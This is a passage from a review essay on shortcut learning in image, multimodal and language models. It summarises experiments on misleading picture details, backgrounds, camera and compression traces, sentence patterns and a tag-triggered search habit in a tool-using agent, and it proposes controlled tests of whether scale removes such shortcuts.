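Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for shortcuts that models had picked up in pretraining. They started with 11,225 questions about pictures that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, and kept those where a misleading detail seemed to have caused the error. An umbrella, for example, may lead a model to answer that it is raining in a sunny picture. For each question they generated ten new pictures with the detail and ten without it. They kept the question only if at least one of three models did at least 30 points worse on the pictures with the detail. This left 124 shortcuts.

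All 15 models in the test did worse than chance on the original pictures. GPT-4o was bound to do badly there, since its own errors supplied the questions, so the generated pictures are a fairer test. Guessing would get 40.7% of those right. The results for three pairs of related models were:

| Smaller and larger model | Ordinary questions | Pictures with a misleading detail | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
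| Llama 3.2, 11 and 90 billion weights | 73.1% and 78.2% | 42.6% and 38.1% | 30 and 40 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 and 32 billion weights | 79.8% and 77.6% | 42.8% and 42.4% | 37 and 35 |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 73.6% and 82.7% | 23.4% and 47.0% | 50 and 36 |

The gap was wider in the larger Llama model, about the same in the two Qwen models and much narrower in GPT-4o than in GPT-4o mini. Scale alone therefore had no consistent effect. The ordinary questions were about different pictures, so part of each gap may come from a difference in difficulty. The generated pictures without the misleading detail would make a better comparison.

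Further training helped much more than using a larger model. The team trained the smaller Qwen model on generated pictures for some shortcuts, then tested it on original pictures for others. Its accuracy on these unfamiliar shortcuts rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. This supports Branwen's belief in varied training data, at least when the variety consists of misleading pictures.

However, the test covered only about 25 shortcuts, and the training reduced the model's overall performance by about 14%. One possible reason is that the model learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which was wrong in all these training examples. That would be a new shortcut, and it would fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right.

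### Changed backgrounds and missing objects

*LeVLJEPA* (Kuhn, Serra and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the background still matters to image encoders after broad training. An encoder is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. The researchers pretrained three encoders, each on about 92 million captioned pictures but with a different method, then trained a simple classifier on each encoder's output.

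The classifiers got 96% to 97% of ordinary photographs right. When the researchers pasted the object onto a background from another photograph of the same class, accuracy fell to between 89% and 91%. With a background from a random class, it fell to between 77% and 80%. The first drop shows that pasting makes pictures harder to classify even when the background fits, so the wrong background itself lowered accuracy by about 11 or 12 points.

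The simple classifiers, rather than the encoders, may have caused some of that. They were trained on photographs in which objects and backgrounds were correlated, and could have given the background too much weight, as the last layer did in the bird experiment.

A more direct test is to remove the object from the image and ask the model whether the object is there. In *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model wrongly answered yes in 56% to 65% of cases where the surroundings suggested the object. Further training designed to weaken the association between objects and their surroundings reduced this to between 12% and 23%, so the model still relied on the surroundings, but much less.

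The same experiments show that the gap between overall and worst-group accuracy can widen even when both improve. In Qwen3-VL, a model with 8 billion weights, one version of this training raised overall accuracy from 62.7% to 82.9% and worst-group accuracy from 46.3% to 62.8%. The gap grew from about 16 percentage points to 20, so judging by the gap alone would give the false impression that the training had made the model worse.

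### Traces of the camera

In Minsky's version of the tank story, the clue was a difference in how two rolls of film had been developed. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, found that modern image encoders pick up similar clues, such as the type of camera or how a program compressed the file. These traces are hardly visible to people, but they correlate with a picture's subject. In a large web collection, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, and pictures of birds and kitchens differ in exposure time.

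To test whether compression affects recognition, the researchers classified each test picture by finding the most similar pictures in a labelled set. In one version, pictures of the right class had the same compression as the test picture, and pictures of other classes had a different one. The other version reversed this. An encoder that ignored compression would do equally well in both. The encoders they tested did not, and those pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, were more sensitive to compression than those pretrained on the usual version.

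The larger collection also had a somewhat stronger link between compression and class. To test whether this link made networks rely on compression, the team recompressed the usual ImageNet pictures with 22 different settings. They assigned one setting to each class and varied how often pictures received their class's setting. The more often they did, the more the trained network relied on compression. With a strong link, accuracy fell on ordinary test pictures but rose on test pictures recompressed in the same way as the training set, so testing on held-out pictures from the recompressed collection would have shown an improvement.

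A further experiment tested the same idea with cameras, using three sets of 6.4 million captioned pictures each from the web collection. The sets differed in how strongly the camera settings were correlated with the topic of the picture. The networks trained on the set with the strongest correlation were the most easily affected by the camera and the worst at recognising what the pictures showed. Since the sets were the same size, the number of pictures can't explain the difference.

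This is strong evidence against the simplest version of Branwen's argument. A broad training set removes a shortcut only if its variety breaks the correlation the shortcut relies on. But the results support another part of the argument. Varying the colours, blurring some pictures and turning some grey during training greatly reduced sensitivity to both compression and cameras. Weakening the effect of one trace generally weakened the effect of others too, so engineers may not need to list every trace in advance.

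### Shortcuts in words

Models that take in both pictures and words can use one as a shortcut for the other. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) tested models that judge a speaker's feelings from a video and a transcript. When the two pointed to different answers, the models followed the words in 53% to 65% of cases. They could often read the video, though, because they got 63% to 73% of the same cases right when the text was removed. Using larger language components, from 0.5 billion to 1.7 billion weights, didn't consistently improve the results.

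Prior knowledge can have the same effect. *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (2026) tested models on software diagrams whose arrows pointed the opposite way from what the names in the boxes suggested. On one set of diagrams, larger Qwen3 models read the arrows better than smaller ones, while larger InternVL3.5 models read them worse. On another set, most of the larger public models did worse than those with 2 billion weights. Broad training teaches a model what is usually true, which helps it read most diagrams but hurts when the arrows contradict the names.

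With text alone, the shortcut can be the grammar of a sentence. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, took language models that had already learned from 3 trillion pieces of text and trained them further on facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each type of fact always came in its own sentence pattern. The table shows how often the models then gave the right answer:

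| Weights | Usual pattern | Pattern from another subject | Same subject, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 42% | 53% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% | 75% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% | 84% |

The larger models handled rewording within a subject much better but were no less vulnerable to a pattern from another subject. This gap was widest in the largest model.

But relying on the pattern was unusually reasonable in this experiment. To avoid giving away the subject, the researchers wrote sentences that state only that two things are associated. A person can be associated with a birthplace, a profession or a prize, and the pattern may be the only sign of which one the question is about. The drop therefore shows that the models learned the link, but it doesn't show that they ignored a clear meaning.

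Tests of models without this extra training gave mixed results. When the researchers used a sentence pattern from another task, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at judging the mood of short messages fell from 85% to 48%. The much larger Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell only from 84% to 81%.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, invented 20,000 people whose surnames strongly but imperfectly predicted facts such as their city of birth. As the link became stronger, models recalled the facts about people in their training data less accurately. Accuracy fell as much in models with a billion weights as in models with 100 million.

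The researchers also asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 factual questions. The models were more confident when the names in the question and their answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because names that often appear together are often connected in fact, and the confidence is a problem only when the answer is wrong.

### An agent that chose a tool because of a tag

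An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as searching the web or running a program. It can take a shortcut on the way to a correct answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that could search the web or run Python code. They trained it on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems, and rewarded it for correct final answers. They added an irrelevant tag, which looked like a reference to a web index, to every factual question.

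They then put the tag on maths problems from a collection outside the training data. The agent searched the web on 40.1% of these problems with the tag and 0.9% without it. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without, so checking only the final answers would have missed almost the whole effect.

The maths problems in training carried tags that looked like computer code, but these tags did not make the agent run code on factual questions. The researchers think this is because the agent had not learned to use Python well. During training its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but hardly changed on maths. If they are right, a more capable agent may pick up more shortcuts of this kind, because it can use more tools reliably. This is still a guess, since the experiment covered only two tools and two kinds of question.

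The tag's meaning also mattered. When the code-like tags were on the factual questions instead, they increased searching by at most 3.5 points. Earlier training must have led the agent to associate a web index with searching, so broad pretraining probably made this shortcut easier to learn.

The remedy was to reward the choice of tool as well as the answer. A second language model judged whether each use of a tool was necessary, and the agent lost half a point for each unnecessary one. Searches on the tagged maths problems fell to 0.2%, and accuracy rose to 92.8%.

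### The strongest models of late 2026

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models, including the strongest public ones, on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in groups of four, and those within a group differ only in details, such as names or the layout of a picture. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used these answers to calculate how often it would get all four questions in a group right four times each, for a total of sixteen correct answers.

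| Model | One answer | All sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread evenly, it would get all sixteen right about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It does much better because its errors are concentrated in a few questions, most of which it gets wrong every time. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model from earlier in 2026 had failed, so these scores also show rapid progress on questions chosen to be hard for AI.

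Most of the remaining errors don't look like shortcuts. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, for example by miscounting objects. About 8% came from a shortcut, in which the model answered a familiar version of the question, such as a well-known riddle, and missed the detail that the researchers had changed. These made up less than 1% of all answers, but only some of the questions allowed this mistake, so the rate on those questions must be higher.

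Failing one question in a group only weakly predicted failing the other three. A shortcut that applied to a whole type of question should have caused more of these failures to occur together. Still, the test was not designed to measure reliance on any particular cue. The controlled experiments above used older or smaller models, so they can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra would ignore a misleading background or an irrelevant tag.

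### What would settle the question

Larger models are more accurate on average in nearly every family studied, with exceptions on particular types of question. The gap shrinks with size only in some cases, such as between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, so there is no general rule that larger models have smaller gaps. None of these studies shows that size or broad pretraining alone makes a model stop using a shortcut. The large reductions in reliance on shortcuts came from changing the pictures, the training examples or the reward.

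Whether the strongest models rely on shortcuts is still an open question, and researchers could test it without access to the weights. They would choose the cues before testing any model, so that no model's past errors affected which questions were included. For each cue, they would make pairs of pictures or questions that differed only in that cue, and other pairs that differed by an equally large but irrelevant change. If a model's answers changed no more often with the cue than with the irrelevant change, that would be good evidence that it didn't use the cue. For agents, they would also have to count changes in actions.

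To separate the effect of model size from that of training data, researchers need to train the models themselves. They could train models of several sizes on the same pictures, once with the natural link between, say, cameras and topics, and once with the link removed. If large models relied on the camera as much as small ones whenever the link was present, money would be better spent on improving the pictures than on making models larger.

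The army's photographs would make a good final test. Researchers could train a small new network and a large pretrained one on photographs in which every tank is in sunshine and every empty wood is under cloud, and then show both networks tanks under cloud. Tanks and weather predict the training labels equally well, so if only the pretrained network recognised the tanks, it must have learned to prefer tanks to weather from its earlier training.
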